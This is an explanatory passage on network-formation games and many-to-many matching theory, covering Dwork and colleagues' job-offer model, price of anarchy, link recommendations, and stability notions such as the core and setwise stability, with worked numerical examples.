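Dwork and colleagues introduced the defection-free condition to study people who hear about jobs through their contacts. As in the co-author model, a contact becomes less useful as they take on more contacts, here because they are less likely to pass a spare job offer to any particular person.

People choose their contacts before any offers arrive, and each link lowers the payoff of both people it connects by γ. Each person then independently receives no offer with probability q, two offers with probability p, and one offer otherwise. A person with two offers keeps one and sends the other to a randomly chosen contact, without asking whether that contact needs it. A person's first offer is worth 1 and a second is worth nothing. Nobody can pass on an offer that came from a contact. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a conference organiser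 with an empty seat on a panel, who invites a colleague, finds that the colleague is busy that day, and has no time to find anyone else.

They assume that p is no larger than q, so a person is no more likely to have a spare offer than to need one. The link cost can be as small as the effort of using a website such as LinkedIn.

### From probabilities to payoffs

Suppose that player i has a contact j, who has dⱼ contacts in total. Player j has a spare offer with probability p and sends it to i with probability 1/dⱼ, so i receives an offer from j with probability p/dⱼ. Player i ends up with nothing only if no outside offer arrives and every contact fails to send one. The payoff is therefore

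uᵢ(g) = 1 − q × (product of (1 − p/dⱼ) over i's contacts j) − γ × dᵢ.

A person without contacts gets 1 − q.

The formula limits how many contacts anyone can have. Suppose Grace has d contacts, one of whom is Ivan. Her link to Ivan raises his chance of having an offer by qp/d, multiplied by the probability that none of his other contacts sends him one. The link is therefore worth at most qp/d to Ivan, and he cuts it if its cost γ is higher than that. So in any equilibrium (here always a defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium) d is at most qp/γ, even if Grace might like more contacts. If γ is greater than qp, nobody keeps any link.

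### Pairs and rings

Let p and q both be 0.5, so that half the people get two offers and the other half get none, and let a link cost 0.075. Nobody can then have more than three contacts. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the payoffs are:

| Contacts each | Chance of having an offer | Payoff at a link cost of 0.075 | Link costs at which this is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | From 0.25 |
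| 1 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.0625 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.0469 to 0.0938 |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.486 | 0.0362 to 0.0579 |

The last column comes from two conditions. When everyone has d contacts, nobody gains by cutting a link if γ is at most (qp/d) × (1 − p/d)^(d − 1), and no two people gain by adding one if γ is at least (qp/(d + 1)) × (1 − p/d)^d. Swapping contacts doesn't help, because the new contact would have d + 1 contacts and the old one has only d.

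Dwork and colleagues, discussing a graph of this case, say that people stop forming links at a cost of about 0.125 and that the next change comes at about 0.096. Their own formula gives 0.25 and 0.09375 for these two costs.

At a cost of 0.075, a network can be pairwise stable if everyone has one contact or if everyone has two. With two contacts each, people form one or more separate rings. They would all be better off in pairs, but the rings are stable because nobody gains by cutting one or both of their links, and no two people gain by adding one.

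If there are at least two people, the payoff formula implies that every equilibrium at this cost consists of separate pairs and rings. Nobody keeps three contacts, because the least useful of the three is never worth more than 0.0703. A person with two contacts keeps both only if the contacts have the same number of links. If they have one each, the three people form a line, and the two at its ends gain by linking. Nobody stays without contacts, because an isolated person can always find somebody who also gains from a link.

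The ranges in the table overlap, so at any link cost at least one of these networks is an equilibrium. Dwork and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for all values of p, q and γ. With an odd number of people, it may be impossible for everyone to have the same odd number of contacts. In that case, their construction gives one person a different number.

### Why contacts have similar numbers of contacts

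In the pairs and rings, people are linked only to others with the same number of contacts. Dwork and colleagues prove a slightly weaker statement for the whole game, that in a large population almost everyone is linked only to people whose number of contacts differs from their own by at most one.

Suppose Grace and Ivan are not linked and have d contacts each, and each has a busy contact who has at least d + 2 contacts. Grace's busy contact sends her an offer with probability at most p/(d + 2). The proof uses defection here, letting Grace and Ivan link to each other and drop their busy contacts. Grace counts Ivan as having d + 1 contacts, because the definition ignores that he drops one, so she expects an offer from him with the higher probability p/(d + 1). She still maintains only d links. Ivan gains in the same way, so the network was not an equilibrium.

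Therefore, all the people with d contacts who have such a busy contact must be linked to each other. At least one of each person's links goes to the busy contact, which leaves at most d − 1 for the others, so there can be at most d of these people.

The rest of the proof bounds the number of exceptions. Since nobody has more than qp/γ contacts, at most (qp/γ)² people have a contact with at least two more links than they have. Setting aside these people and all their contacts removes at most (qp/γ)² × (1 + qp/γ) people. None of the remaining people, and none of their contacts, has a contact with two or more extra links, so each remaining person's number of links differs from each contact's by at most one. With p and q at 0.5 and a cost of 0.075, the bound allows 48 exceptions whatever the size of the population, though the actual number is zero.

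The basic game does not need the defection step. (This calculation is this report's own, not the paper's.) Suppose Grace's busy contact has D contacts, with D at least d + 2, and the link to this contact is worth its cost. If she keeps that link and adds one to Ivan, the new link raises her chance of an offer by (D − p)/(d + 1) times as much as the old one does. That ratio is greater than 1 because p is less than 1, so the new link is also worth its cost. The same reasoning applies to Ivan. Both would gain just by linking, so the network already fails the one-link test.

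Similar reasoning covers every other defection in this game. If Grace would gain by replacing a busier contact with a new one, she would also gain by adding the new contact and keeping the old one. If no contact she drops is busier than the new one would be, she would do at least as well by keeping one of them instead of making the new link, so that she is only cutting links. So, apart from ties, the defection-free equilibria of the basic game are the same as its pairwise stable networks.

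### People with different prospects

Defection matters once some people are more likely than others to have spare offers. Dwork and colleagues extend the game to give each person their own probabilities, and prove that almost everyone then links to people who are about as likely to send them an offer as to receive one from them. Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily. Here it arises even though no one prefers similar people, because a person who gives more than they receive can usually find someone else in the same position.

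Suppose Grace and Ivan each get either no offer or two, with equal probability. Lena and Kurt also get no offer half the time, but get two with a probability of only 0.22. Links cost 0.1, Grace is linked to Lena, and Ivan is linked to Kurt. Grace has these options:

| Grace's contacts | Her payoff, as the definition counts it |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 |
| Lena | 0.51 |
| Lena and Ivan | 0.5075 |
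| Ivan | 0.525 |

Ivan's options are the same as Grace's, with Kurt in place of Lena. Neither Grace nor Ivan gains by cutting a link, or by adding one without cutting another, and no other pair gains by linking, so the network is pairwise stable. But it is not defection-free, because Grace and Ivan both gain if they drop their current contacts and link to each other.

Once Grace and Ivan have left, a link between Lena and Kurt is just worth its cost to each of them. Grace and Ivan now get 0.65 each, while Lena and Kurt each fall from 0.65 to 0.51. The total stays at 2.32, so in this example the defections only move payoff from the people with poor prospects to those with good ones.

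### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the highest total payoff that any network could give, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the best possible network.

Separate pairs give the highest total when the number of people is even and γ is at most qp. Each person with contacts sends out a spare offer with probability p, and it reaches somebody without an outside offer with probability q. Passing on offers can therefore add at most qp per person with contacts, and each such person pays for at least one link. Pairs reach this limit because nobody in a pair can receive two spare offers. Dwork and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing arithmetic and geometric averages.

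In a ring, two contacts can send their spare offers to the same person. Among a thousand people with p and q at 0.5, an average of 750 have an offer in pairs, compared with 719 in rings. At a cost of 0.075 per link, this congestion accounts for 0.031 of the difference in payoff, and the cost of the second link accounts for the rest. The price of anarchy is 0.675/0.569, or about 1.19. The general theorem of Dwork and colleagues gives a range of 1.19 to 1.53 here because it allows for slightly unequal numbers of contacts, but pairs and rings are the only equilibria at this cost.

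When links are free, every new link helps both people who form it, so the only equilibrium is the complete network. In a large population, each person then gets about 1 − q × e^(−p). With p and q at 0.5, that is 0.697, compared with 0.75 in pairs, a ratio of 1.08. Dwork and colleagues find that the highest ratio without link costs is hardly any higher than this and occurs at a p of about 0.55, which violates their assumption that p is at most q.

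The inefficiency in well-known network games comes from free riding, where some people benefit from links that others pay for. In the job-offer game, nobody benefits from a link between two other people, but the equilibria are inefficient even when links cost nothing.

Surprisingly, the ratio is higher when links are very cheap than when they are free. As γ falls towards zero, the number of contacts in the worst equilibrium rises to about qp × e^(−p)/γ, so each person's total spending on links stays close to qp × e^(−p). With p and q at 0.5, people spend about 0.152 each, however little a single link costs. Their payoff is about 0.545, and the ratio is 1.38 instead of 1.08. (The population must be large enough for people to have that many contacts.)

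The ratio approaches 2 if offers are also very rare, with p close to 0 and q equal to 1 − p. A person without contacts then has an offer with probability p, and contacts roughly double that probability. People in pairs keep nearly all of this gain because links are almost free, while people in the worst equilibrium spend nearly all of it on links.

### Cheaper links and better information

Since people form too many links, a platform might try to help by making links harder to form. Dwork and colleagues show that a higher link cost makes everyone with contacts worse off if the network stays the same, but can help by ruling out a bad equilibrium. When p and q are both 0.5, rings are possible at a cost just below 0.09375 and give each person 0.531. Just above that cost, pairs are the only equilibrium in which everyone has the same number of contacts, and they give each person 0.656. A platform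 would have to know p, q and the current cost quite precisely to use this.

A platform could also show who needs an offer, as LinkedIn does with its "open to work" label. In a second version of the game, people send spare offers only to contacts without an outside offer. This never hurts anyone if the network stays the same, but it makes links more valuable, so people may form more of them.

At the same cost of 0.075, the payoff formula for that version still gives 0.675 in a pair, because information makes no difference when there is only one possible recipient. But a link between members of two different pairs is now worth 0.094 to each of them instead of 0.0625, which is more than the cost, so they form it and the pairs are no longer an equilibrium. A ring of five or more people is an equilibrium and gives each of them 0.655. So information helps people who would otherwise have been in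 a ring, where they got 0.569, and can harm people who would have been in pairs.

### Unequal outcomes for identical people

Pairs and rings can exist side by side in one equilibrium. When a link costs 0.075, a new link between a person in a ring and a person in a pair would be worth only 0.070 to the first and 0.042 to the second, and neither would gain by replacing old contacts with it. Everyone starts with the same chances, but some people get 0.675 and others 0.569.

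Dwork and colleagues measure such gaps with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same payoff and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The most unequal mixture of pairs and rings in this example has about 48% of people in pairs and a coefficient of 0.043. (The general formula in their theorem has an extra factor of one half, so it would give half this value.) Across all possible parameters, the coefficient can reach at least 0.10, in a case where offers are very rare and the better-off 45% of the population get 55% of the total payoff. The network alone creates some inequality, but not much compared with most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, for which they give a range of 0.25 to 0.4.

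They also prove that people in the same equilibrium can differ in their number of contacts by any amount. For example, if p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and a link costs 0.006, some people can be in pairs while others have six contacts each. However, their proof takes p close to 1, which again violates the assumption that p is at most q.

### Whose cuts count?

These results depend on how the definition treats two people who link and drop old contacts. Each person's payoff is calculated as if only they had dropped any. The 2024 paper misprints the second person's payoff in the formal condition, but its calculations clearly treat a new contact as having one more link than before, even if that contact drops others. A follow-up by Dwork, Hays and colleagues, *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations*, prints the condition correctly.

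The results would change a great deal if each person counted the other's cuts as well as their own, according to this report's own calculations, which appear in neither paper. Suppose Grace and Ivan are unlinked members of a ring in which links cost 0.075. If both dropped their old contacts and became a pair, each one's payoff would rise from 0.569 to 0.675. But under the definition, Grace assumes that Ivan would keep both his old contacts and have three in total, which would give her only 0.508, so she refuses and the ring counts as an equilibrium. If each also counted the other's cuts, they would leave to form a pair, and no ring of more than three people would be an equilibrium.

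The price of anarchy would then almost disappear in a large population. Any two unlinked people who both got less than the payoff of a pair would leave their contacts and form a pair, so in equilibrium all the people below that payoff would have to be linked to each other. There could be at most 1 + qp/γ of them, however large the population.

But there might be no equilibrium. At a link cost of 0.05, no network in which everyone has the same number of contacts would survive in a large population:

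| Contacts each | Payoff at a link cost of 0.05 | What two unlinked people do | Their new payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Link | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.7 | Link and keep their old contacts | 0.7125 |
| 2 | 0.619 | Link and drop all their old contacts | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.561 | Link and drop all their old contacts | 0.7 |

People with four or more contacts each would also do better by leaving to form a pair. The population has to be large because a small group may contain no unlinked people. For example, three people who are all linked to each other would stay that way.

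Networks with unequal numbers of contacts are not stable either. At most six people can get less than 0.7, since they must all be linked to each other and nobody keeps more than five contacts. The average payoff cannot exceed 0.7, so the number who get more is also limited. Everyone else gets exactly 0.7, and checking the possible combinations of contacts shows that only members of separate pairs do. A large population would therefore contain at least two such pairs, and a member of one would gain by linking to a member of the other.

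Grace should count Ivan's cuts only if he would really make them. At a cost of 0.075 he would, because if Grace drops all her old contacts, Ivan gets 0.675 by doing the same and 0.6625 by keeping one of his. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, so the definition seems too cautious here. It counts the ring as stable only because it rules out an agreement that both people would honour. In the co-author model, by contrast, the same kind of agreement was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

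At a cost of 0.05, the agreement breaks down because, if Grace drops all her old contacts, Ivan gets 0.7125 by keeping one of his and 0.7 by keeping none. If both keep one, each again has two contacts with two links each, and gets 0.619. So unless people can make binding promises, a rule that ignores the other person's cuts gives a more sensible prediction than one under which no network lasts.

### Recommended links between unequal groups

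The follow-up divides the population into a privileged group, whose members tend to receive more outside offers, and an unprivileged group. A platform can recommend a fixed number of links to each person, and these cost nothing. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2025) circulated a full version with proofs in March 2025, and the paper appeared in June 2026.

An example with two groups of equal size, privileged and unprivileged, illustrates the main results. Privileged people get either no offer or two, with probability 0.5 each. Unprivileged people get no offer with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1. The platform either recommends nothing or gives each person one free link to somebody in the other group. All other links cost 0.12.

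| | Privileged | Unprivileged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Network without recommendations | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.365 |
| One free link between groups each | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Without recommendations, privileged people pair up only with each other, even though nobody prefers their own group. A link to an unprivileged person is worth only 0.05 to them, and a link between two unprivileged people is worth 0.09, both less than the cost of a link. The network raises the ratio between the groups' payoffs from 5 to 6.3. Dwork and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the link cost is low enough for privileged people to link to each other but too high for unprivileged people to do so.

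Free links between groups send spare offers to people who are likely to need them. The follow-up proves that, if the groups are unequal enough and link costs are in a suitable range, recommending only such links raises both the average payoff and the payoff of the worst-off person, whichever equilibrium results. Privileged people can still lose, and in the example their payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.55. In the calculations of Dwork and colleagues, adding free links eventually lowers the average payoff, because offers increasingly go to people who already have one.

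The existence result is weaker than the one for the original game. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists when links cost too much for unprivileged people to form any without a recommendation, and leaves the other cases open.

The benefits of recommended links also depend on whose dropped links are taken into account. In the example, two privileged people could raise their payoffs from 0.55 to 0.63 by dropping their free contacts and forming a pair. The definition rules this out because each assumes that the other will keep the free contact, which would leave them with 0.505. This time the assumption is reasonable, because a free link always helps the person who has it. Each would want to keep theirs whatever the other did, and if both did so, each would get 0.5425. Such agreements therefore don't threaten the recommended network unless privileged people can commit to dealing only with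 each other.

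## Firms and workers with several partners each

In the job-offer game, people's contacts differ only in how likely they are to pass on an offer. A firm that hires several people usually cares who they are and how well they work together. Some of those workers may also have a second job. Matching theorists call this a many-to-many market because it has two sides, like Gale and Shapley's marriage market, but participants on both sides may have several partners.

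Echenique and Oviedo (2006), in *A theory of stability in many-to-many matching markets*, give the example of teachers in Argentina, 35% of whom work in more than one school. They also show that one person with two jobs can affect a whole market. In their example, a well-known researcher works at the lowest-ranked university because it is in her home town, and every other university hires two academics. If she can also work part-time at the top university, it drops one of its two recruits to make room for her. That person displaces somebody at the second university, and so on down the ranking, so her part-time contract changes the staff of every other university, even if there are 50 of them.

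### Choice functions and blocking pairs

Each firm ranks sets of workers, and each worker ranks sets of firms. A set is acceptable to a firm or worker if they prefer it to having no partners. A firm with two places finds every set of three or more workers unacceptable.

Player i's choice function, written Chᵢ(S), gives the subset that i likes best from any set S of available partners. Suppose a firm has two places to fill and prefers Yasmin to Xavier and Xavier to Wanda. If only Xavier and Wanda are available, it chooses both. If all three are available, it chooses Yasmin and Xavier.

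Write M(i) for the current partners of i. Nobody wants to cut any links if Chᵢ(M(i)) = M(i) for every player i. A firm f and a worker w who are not linked form a blocking pair if each would choose the other from a pool of their current partners and the newcomer:

w is in Ch_f(M(f) ∪ {w}) and f is in Ch_w(M(w) ∪ {f}).

A matching is stable if nobody wants to cut any links and there is no blocking pair.

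This is equivalent to the defection-free condition if payoffs depend only on a player's own partners, no player is indifferent between two sets of partners, and players may cut any number of links at once.

The proof starts with cuts. A player gains by cutting links exactly when they prefer some proper subset of M(i) to M(i) itself, which means that Chᵢ(M(i)) ≠ M(i). The two conditions are therefore equivalent for cuts, and we can assume from here on that no player gains by cutting links.

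Let i and j be an unlinked pair. If i would choose j from the pool, the chosen set contains j and so differs from M(i). Since i is never indifferent, i strictly prefers the chosen set, and can get it by linking to j and dropping the old partners outside that set. Conversely, suppose that i would gain by linking to j and dropping some old partners. Then the best subset of the pool is also better than M(i). It must contain j, because no subset of M(i) is better than M(i) itself. So i gains from a defection with j exactly when i would choose j. The same is true with the roles reversed, so i and j both gain exactly when they are a blocking pair.

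The proof needs all three assumptions. If payoffs depended on what a partner does elsewhere, players could not rank sets of partners. If players could be indifferent, the best subset might not be unique. If players could cut only one link at a time, the workshop owner would count as content with a supplier and a customer despite preferring neither.

Pongou and Serrano use the same test for their men and women but call it "pairwise stable", as matching theorists do.

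### Substitutes and deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance still finds a stable matching if partners are substitutes, meaning that a player who chooses b from a set of possible partners also chooses b from any subset that contains b. Losing one possible partner therefore never makes another less attractive. A firm that ranks workers individually and fills its two places from the top of the list meets this condition.

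Suppose three firms and three workers have two places each, and everyone would rather fill a place than leave it empty:

| Firm | Ranking | Worker | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Xavier, Yasmin, Wanda | Wanda | A, C, B |
| B | Wanda, Yasmin, Xavier | Xavier | B, C, A |
| C | Yasmin, Xavier, Wanda | Yasmin | A, B, C |

In each stage, every firm makes offers to the workers it would choose from those who have not rejected it. Each worker holds the best set of offers and rejects the rest.

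| Stage | New offers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to Xavier and Yasmin, B to Wanda and Yasmin, C to Yasmin and Xavier | Yasmin holds A and B and rejects C; Xavier holds A and C; Wanda holds B |
| 2 | C to Wanda | Wanda holds B and C |

Three links are missing at the end. Firm A doesn't want Wanda and firm B doesn't want Xavier, because each firm already has its two favourites. Firm C would like to replace Wanda with Yasmin, but Yasmin already has her two favourites.

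The procedure relies on substitutability on both sides. A firm that loses one worker still wants the others who hold its offers, so it never has to withdraw an offer. A worker who has rejected an offer never wants it back when further offers arrive. At the end, a firm and worker who are not linked can't be a blocking pair, because either the worker rejected the firm and still doesn't want it, or the worker was available and the firm chose others.

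If the workers make the offers instead, each gets their two favourite firms in the first stage. Compared with the first matching, firms A and B exchange Wanda and Xavier. The two matchings are the only stable ones. A and B prefer the first, Wanda and Xavier prefer the second, and C and Yasmin have the same partners in both.

Roth (1984), in *Stability and Polarization of Interests in Job Matching*, proved that a stable matching exists if every firm and worker regards potential partners as substitutes. Among the stable matchings, one is best for every firm and worst for every worker, and another is the reverse.

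When firms and workers can each have several partners, each side still has a best stable matching, but the reason is less clear than in the marriage market. In the marriage market, if every firm picks the worker it prefers from two stable matchings, no two firms pick the same worker, and the resulting matching is also stable. Repeating this leads to the best stable matching for the firms. Roth (1985), in *Conflict and Coincidence of Interest in Job Matching*, showed that this argument fails when both sides can have several partners.

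### Partners who complement each other

Without substitutability, there may be no stable matching. Guiñazú and colleagues give a small example in their proofs. Suppose a restaurant wants to hire a chef and a waiter. It would hire the chef alone, but not the waiter alone. A canteen has one job, which either of them could do, and prefers the waiter. The chef would rather work at the canteen and the waiter at the restaurant, and each wants only one job.

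| Restaurant hires | Canteen hires | Blocking pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chef and waiter | Nobody | Chef and canteen |
| Nobody | Chef | Waiter and canteen |
| Nobody | Waiter | Chef and restaurant |
| Chef | Waiter | Waiter and restaurant |
| Chef | Nobody | Waiter and restaurant |
| Nobody | Nobody | Waiter and canteen |

In each of the first three rows, the blocking pair's move leads to the next row, and in the fourth it leads back to the first. (After the chef leaves for the canteen, the restaurant also dismisses the waiter.) The only other possibility is that the restaurant has a waiter but no chef, and then it would dismiss the waiter. So no matching is stable.

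A stronger complementarity can restore stability. Suppose the restaurant wants both workers or neither, and the canteen hires the waiter, leaving the chef without a job and the restaurant without staff. This matching is stable because the restaurant would refuse either worker alone, so it is never part of a blocking pair.

Guiñazú and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They call a firm's preferences pseudo-substitutable if some sets can be deleted from its list of acceptable sets so that the shortened list meets two requirements. The shortened list must satisfy substitutability, and, starting from any set that remains, the firm must still take on every extra worker it would have taken on before. Any matching that is stable under the shortened lists is also stable under the original ones, so a stable matching exists whenever everyone's preferences are pseudo-substitutable.

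The both-or-neither restaurant can delete its only acceptable set and hire nobody. The first restaurant cannot delete anything, because it would hire the chef when it has no staff and would then add the waiter, so both the chef alone and the pair must stay on its list. Guiñazú and colleagues prove that their condition cannot be relaxed further. For any firm that violates the condition, they construct a market with that firm, another firm and a set of workers in which everyone else satisfies the condition but no stable matching exists.

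The stable matching they find can be an unconvincing prediction. The both-or-neither restaurant, the chef and the waiter would all gain if the restaurant hired both workers at once, which would take only two phone calls. Guiñazú and colleagues defend matchings of this kind because people may withdraw after a match. In their example, a hospital likes one pair of doctors best but would not want either of them alone. It likes a second pair less, but would keep either of those two if the other withdrew. Their method selects the second pair. The risk of withdrawal is a good reason for a clearinghouse to recommend that pair, but a hospital that can approach doctors directly may still try for the first.

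Complements cause fewer problems in large markets. Suppose there are two restaurants, two canteens, two chefs and two waiters, and nobody distinguishes between workers or employers of the same type. One restaurant can hire a chef and a waiter while the other stays closed, and the canteens can hire the other two workers. This matching is stable. The chef at the restaurant would like to move to a canteen, but neither canteen would gain from the change. The waiter at the canteen would like to move to a restaurant, but one already has a waiter and the other has no chef.

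With n restaurants, n canteens, n chefs and n waiters, stability requires exactly half of the restaurants to open, so a stable matching exists only if n is even. But if n is 101, only one of each has to be left unsettled, which hardly matters in a market of that size.

Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Stable Matching in Large Economies*, study a few firms that hire from a continuum of workers, so many that each one is negligible. They prove that a stable matching exists despite complementarities if each firm's choice is convex and changes continuously with the available workforce. Greinecker and Vocke consider markets in which every participant is negligible and may have several partners. They show that stable outcomes exist in these markets even without substitutability if payoffs vary continuously with the terms of the contracts. Earlier work had shown this for a limited number of types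 of people and contracts. Greinecker and Vocke extend it to unlimited variety, such as a continuous range of incomes.

### When pairs are not enough

Allowing larger groups to deviate together does not change which matchings are stable in a marriage market, but it can when participants on both sides may have several partners. According to the review *The Stable Marriage Problem* (2021), pairwise stability is too weak a test to show that a many-to-many matching would last.

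Take two firms, G and H, and two workers, Iris and Jonas. There are four possible links, and each is good for one end and bad for the other:

| Link | Firm gets | Worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| G and Iris | 2 | −1 |
| H and Iris | −1 | 2 |
| H and Jonas | 2 | −1 |
| G and Jonas | −1 | 2 |

Suppose each firm's or worker's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its individual links. Firm G wants to link with Iris, Iris with firm H, H with Jonas, and Jonas with G, but none of them wants the link in return.

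With no links, everyone gets 0. No pair would form a link, because one of them would fall to −1. With all four links, everyone gets 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than 0, but everyone would then want to cut their bad link and get 2. Each link is bad for one of its ends, so if everyone did this, no links would be left. The only stable matching is therefore the one with no links, which is also the only defection-free network.

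Konishi and Ünver (2003) give an example with the same preferences in *Credible Group-Stability in General Multi-Partner Matching Problems*. The market resembles a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who keeps a bad link loses 1 and somebody else gains 2.

### The core

The core is the set of matchings that no group can improve on by breaking away. In Echenique and Oviedo's definition, the members of a group may rearrange the links among themselves but must cut all links to outsiders. The group improves on a matching if at least one member gains and none loses. When only one side can have several partners and partners are substitutes, the core contains exactly the stable matchings.

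Here the core contains only the network with all four links. To see why no group can improve on it, suppose firm G joins a breakaway group. G needs Iris, its only good partner, so she must join too. She will join only if she keeps her link to H, which needs Jonas, who needs G. The group therefore contains both firms and both workers, and each needs the link to their good partner, which together make up the four links they already have.

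The network with no links is not in the core, because all four players can move to the full network. In any other network, somebody has only a bad link and would do better alone.

The core therefore selects a network in which everyone wants to cut a link. This happens because firm G cannot dismiss Jonas without also losing Iris, unless she joins its group. Konishi and Ünver point out that Iris has no reason to leave when G dismisses Jonas, because she doesn't care whether G and Jonas are linked. Echenique and Oviedo make the same objection using a larger example with three firms and three workers.

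The definition would suit a consortium that expels any member who drops a partner, since cutting one link would then mean losing them all, but it does not suit ordinary jobs. It can also rule out every matching, as in Konishi and Ünver's example of a market with five firms and five workers, where the core is empty although a stable matching exists.

### Setwise stability

Setwise stability corrects the rule about outsiders. Roth introduced the idea in 1984, and Marilda Sotomayor examined how it differs from the core and from the test for pairs in *Three remarks on the many-to-many stable matching problem* (1999). In the version that Echenique and Oviedo take from Sotomayor, a matching is setwise stable if nobody wants to cut any links and no group can make a change that meets these conditions:

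- New links join only members of the group, but members may keep any of their old links to outsiders.
- Every member strictly gains.
- After the change, no member wants to cut any links.

In the empty network, Iris, Jonas and the two firms can all gain by forming all four links, but each would then want to cut one. The third condition rules out this move, so the empty network is setwise stable. Without that condition, a network would have to be a strong equilibrium outcome, and none is. The four of them would leave the empty network together, and in every other network someone would gain by cutting a link alone.

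The third condition doesn't remove every dispute about groups. Suppose Iris, Jonas, G and H have two places each and all their possible partners are now acceptable. Each of the four values their favourite at 6 and the one who favours them at 1. Each also has two regular partners, worth 3 and 2, who want nobody else.

If everyone keeps their regular partners, each of the four gets 5. There is no blocking pair, because each of the four is worth only 1 to their favourite, who would have to give up a partner worth at least 2 to link with them. But all four can drop their regular partners together and form the four links between them. Each then gets 6 + 1 = 7 and does not want to cut a link. The stable matching is therefore not setwise stable.

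No other matching is setwise stable either. Every link among the four is worth only 1 to one of the two partners, and anyone with a partner worth only 1 could replace that partner with a regular partner, who is always willing.

Echenique and Oviedo found a condition that prevents this. Partners are strong substitutes for a player if, whenever the player would choose partner b alongside some set of partners, they would also choose b alongside any worse set. Echenique and Oviedo prove that if workers are substitutes for firms and firms are strong substitutes for workers, the setwise stable matchings are the same as the stable ones, and at least one exists. The same holds with the roles reversed.

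Iris violates the condition. She prefers partners worth 6 and 1 to partners worth 3 and 2, and she would keep the partner worth 1 if the only other one available were worth 6, but not if the others available were worth 3 and 2. If she and Jonas instead judged a pair of partners by the worse one, they would refuse to join the group, and the regular matching would be setwise stable.

This condition is demanding, and Echenique and Oviedo accept that it may be too strong when people have a fixed number of places and find everybody acceptable. They argue that it is easier to satisfy when people find few partners acceptable. In the American clearinghouse for junior doctors in 2003, applicants listed an average of 7.45 hospital programmes out of 3,719, though they may have kept their lists short for strategic reasons.

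They also describe what a group needs to block a stable matching in the sense of the core. If partners are substitutes, the group's new links must include a cycle in which each member wants to link to the next, but the next doesn't want the link. The cycle from G to Iris, H, Jonas and back to G is the smallest possible in a two-sided market.

A group whose new links form no closed loop cannot upset the empty network in the first market. Such a group of n people has at most n − 1 new links, and each link benefits only one person, so at least one member gains nothing. Greinecker and Vocke prove that their very large markets always have an outcome that withstands every group whose new links connect its members without a loop.

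### Deals that the members would break

Konishi and Ünver instead ask whether a group's members would carry out its plan. They call a plan executable if no member would rather cut a new link, or keep an old partner in place of a new one. A matching is credibly group-stable if no group has an executable plan that benefits all its members.

The plan that gives everyone 7 is not executable, because Iris would get 9 instead of 7 by keeping the regular partner worth 3 and turning away the firm worth 1. The other three have the same incentive, so the regular matching is credibly group-stable although it isn't setwise stable.

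| Test | No links, when bad links are worth −1 | All four links, when bad links are worth −1 | Regular partners, when the least wanted partner is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, or defection-free | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Core | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Strong equilibrium | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Setwise stable | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Credibly group-stable | Passes | Fails | Passes |

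The first and last rows agree, and Konishi and Ünver prove that they always do if preferences are responsive. Preferences are responsive when a player who prefers one partner to another does so regardless of who the player's other partners are. The published version, *Credible group stability in many-to-many matching problems* (Konishi and Ünver, 2006), allows people on one side to have separate categories of partners. British medical graduates, for example, needed both a medical and a surgical post.

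Their 2003 draft also connects the result to Myerson's link announcement game. Under the same kind of preferences, the stable matchings are exactly the outcomes of that game's coalition-proof equilibria, in which no group can gain by deviating together unless a smaller group of its members would then break the agreement.

Echenique and Oviedo reach a similar conclusion without any joint moves. In their game, every firm first announces the workers it wants. The workers see these lists and then announce the firms they want, and a firm and a worker link if each has named the other. If partners are substitutes, the stable matchings are exactly the outcomes in which everyone makes their best choice at both stages. A firm and a worker who want each other no longer stay unlinked because neither names the other, since the firm can expect a willing worker to name it back. In the first market, G, H,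 Iris and Jonas still form no links, because Iris would turn down G and H has no reason to name her.

Some historical evidence also suggests that the test for pairs is useful. Konishi and Ünver cite Roth's study of regional clearinghouses for British medical graduates. Many regions whose method could produce blocking pairs abandoned it, while the schemes that used deferred acceptance survived. Removing blocking pairs seems to have been enough to keep those schemes running, though this doesn't show that larger groups never cause trouble.

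If G, H, Iris and Jonas can make binding promises, they should sign a contract that gives each of them a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If they can't, the predictions of the defection-free condition still hold when groups of any size can deviate, at least when people's payoffs depend only on their own partners and preferences are responsive.

### When other people's links matter

The network condition goes further than matching theory by allowing payoffs to depend on links between other people. Both the co-author model and the job-offer game have such effects, which economists call externalities. A choice function cannot describe these preferences, because how much Nora values Omar as a co-author depends on his other projects. The defection-free condition requires only a payoff for each network.

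When there are externalities, a group considering a change has to predict how everyone else will react, which hardly matters otherwise. *Matching Games with Additive Externalities* (Brânzei, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) compares three assumptions about that reaction. A neutral group expects no reaction. An optimistic group expects outsiders to do whatever is best for the group, and a pessimistic group expects them to do whatever harms it most. Optimism makes more changes look attractive, so fewer matchings are stable.

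In their model, every link gives each player a fixed amount, positive or negative, whether or not the player is part of it. A player's payoff is the sum of these amounts over all links. A variation on one of their examples has a supplier and two rival shops. The supplier gets 1 from each contract. A shop gets 1 from its own contract and loses 3 if its rival has one.

| Contracts | Supplier | First shop | Second shop |
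|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First shop only | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Both shops | 2 | −2 | −2 |

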